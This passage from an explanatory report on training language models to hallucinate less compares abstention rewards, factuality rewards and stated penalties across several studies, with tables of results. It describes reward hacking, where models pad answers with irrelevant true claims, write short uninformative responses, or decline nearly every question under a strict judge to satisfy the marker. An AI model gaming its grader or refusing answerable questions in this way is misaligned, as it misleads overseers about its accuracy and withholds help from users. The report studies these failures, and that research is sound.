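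A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

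Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 because it gives the highest score, but they calculated that score with the same values of 1, 0 and −1. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the most cautious version would score nearly 52 and the recommended one about 49. The best setting therefore depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) marked responses against web pages instead of reference answers. They saved up to ten pages for each training question, and a model with 32 billion parameters compared each response with relevant extracts. A response earned 1 if nothing in it contradicted the extracts and 0 otherwise. The table compares this all-or-nothing reward with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the general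 quality of responses.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | General quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Imitating the model's most accurate responses | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| Preferring the more accurate of two responses | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

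Imitation and preference training used a fixed set of responses written before training began, while reinforcement learning grades new responses as the model changes. Wei and colleagues also found that using new responses worked better. Preference training on a fixed set left the Llama model wrong on 43.7% of CRAG questions, no better than before. Collecting new responses after each round cut this to 29.5% by the third round, but the error rate rose to 33.9% in the fourth.

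Marking thousands of new responses takes a lot of computing. Chen and colleagues ran four copies of the marker on a cluster of eight high-end processors. But checking each response as a whole was two to four times as fast as splitting it into claims and checking each one.

Training with the all-or-nothing reward removed few correct statements from long answers. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and its share of correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correct answers fell from about 49% to 44%.

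These models answered from memory, as only the marker had access to the web pages during training. The results are therefore good evidence that training can reduce guessing, but they don't show whether it stops a generator from taking a detail from a similar document. Wei and colleagues' tests with retrieved text are closer to GenQA, although they don't separate errors by cause.

### Satisfying the marker instead of being right

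Training a model on scores increases whatever the scores reward, which may differ from the truth. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on a language model's scores for general quality, the share of wrong claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so there was little reward for accuracy.

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that were supported could raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements or by replacing details with safe generalities. Its wrong claims fell by a third, but its general quality score dropped from 54.7 to 42.2.

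A judge that is too strict can be just as harmful. When Wei and colleagues replaced their LLM judge with a simple rule-based one, the model began to decline nearly every question. It answered only 3.6% of the questions wrongly but, judging by the published scores, gave almost no correct answers either. The rules probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which made abstaining the safer choice.

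Chen and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit because it gives no partial credit. But "I don't know" also earns the full reward, since it contradicts nothing. An answer can never earn more than that and may earn less, so the reward alone would favor declining every question. A second term in the training objective prevents this:

objective = reward − β × distance from the original model

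The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. If β is large enough, the model keeps most of its original answers and changes mainly those that earn no reward. The objection is correct when β is too small. In one test, the model learned to write short, uninformative responses, and tripling β prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which helped limit the side effects.

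Using a different marker for the final test helps to show whether the gains are real. Chen and colleagues trained with one company's model as the marker, then measured hallucination with another company's model and a different procedure, which checked each claim separately. Wei and colleagues had three models mark the same test answers, and found error rates of 19.4%, 20.2% and 18.2% after training, compared with 42.9% to 45.3% before. The improvement also held on three question sets that the researchers hadn't used in training. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned one marker's quirks.

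These checks can't rule out mistakes that all the markers share. If a reference answer is wrong, training on it will make the generator more likely to give the same false answer. A lucky guess also gets full marks. Wei and colleagues added a reward for sound reasoning, which raised the reasoning score from 56.6 to 59.1 but slightly lowered the overall truthfulness score.

### Stating the penalty in the question

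A developer can also apply the scoring rule without retraining the model. Kalai and colleagues told the model the penalty for a wrong answer by adding the rule to each SimpleQA question. The table shows the average score per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Not stated, with consistency check | Stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
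| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the penalty improved every model's score, and the models usually abstained more as the penalty rose. For GPT-5, the consistency check helped more than the instruction did. For Grok 4, the two had almost the same effect, but the instruction doesn't require extra calls to the model.

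The instructions can also encourage guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Guessing produced some correct answers that the model had been withholding, but it added far more wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues argue that tests with stated penalties would give developers a reason to adopt methods such as the consistency check. The check lowers accuracy in ordinary tests, so developers who want a high score have a reason to leave it out. When the penalty was stated, the check improved the score at every level, including zero. At zero, however, abstaining could not help, so the system chose the better of the two answers instead of comparing them for consistency.

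Stating a penalty doesn't make a model's confidence accurate. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Users also rarely state a penalty with their questions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the developer of a finished product would have to choose one.
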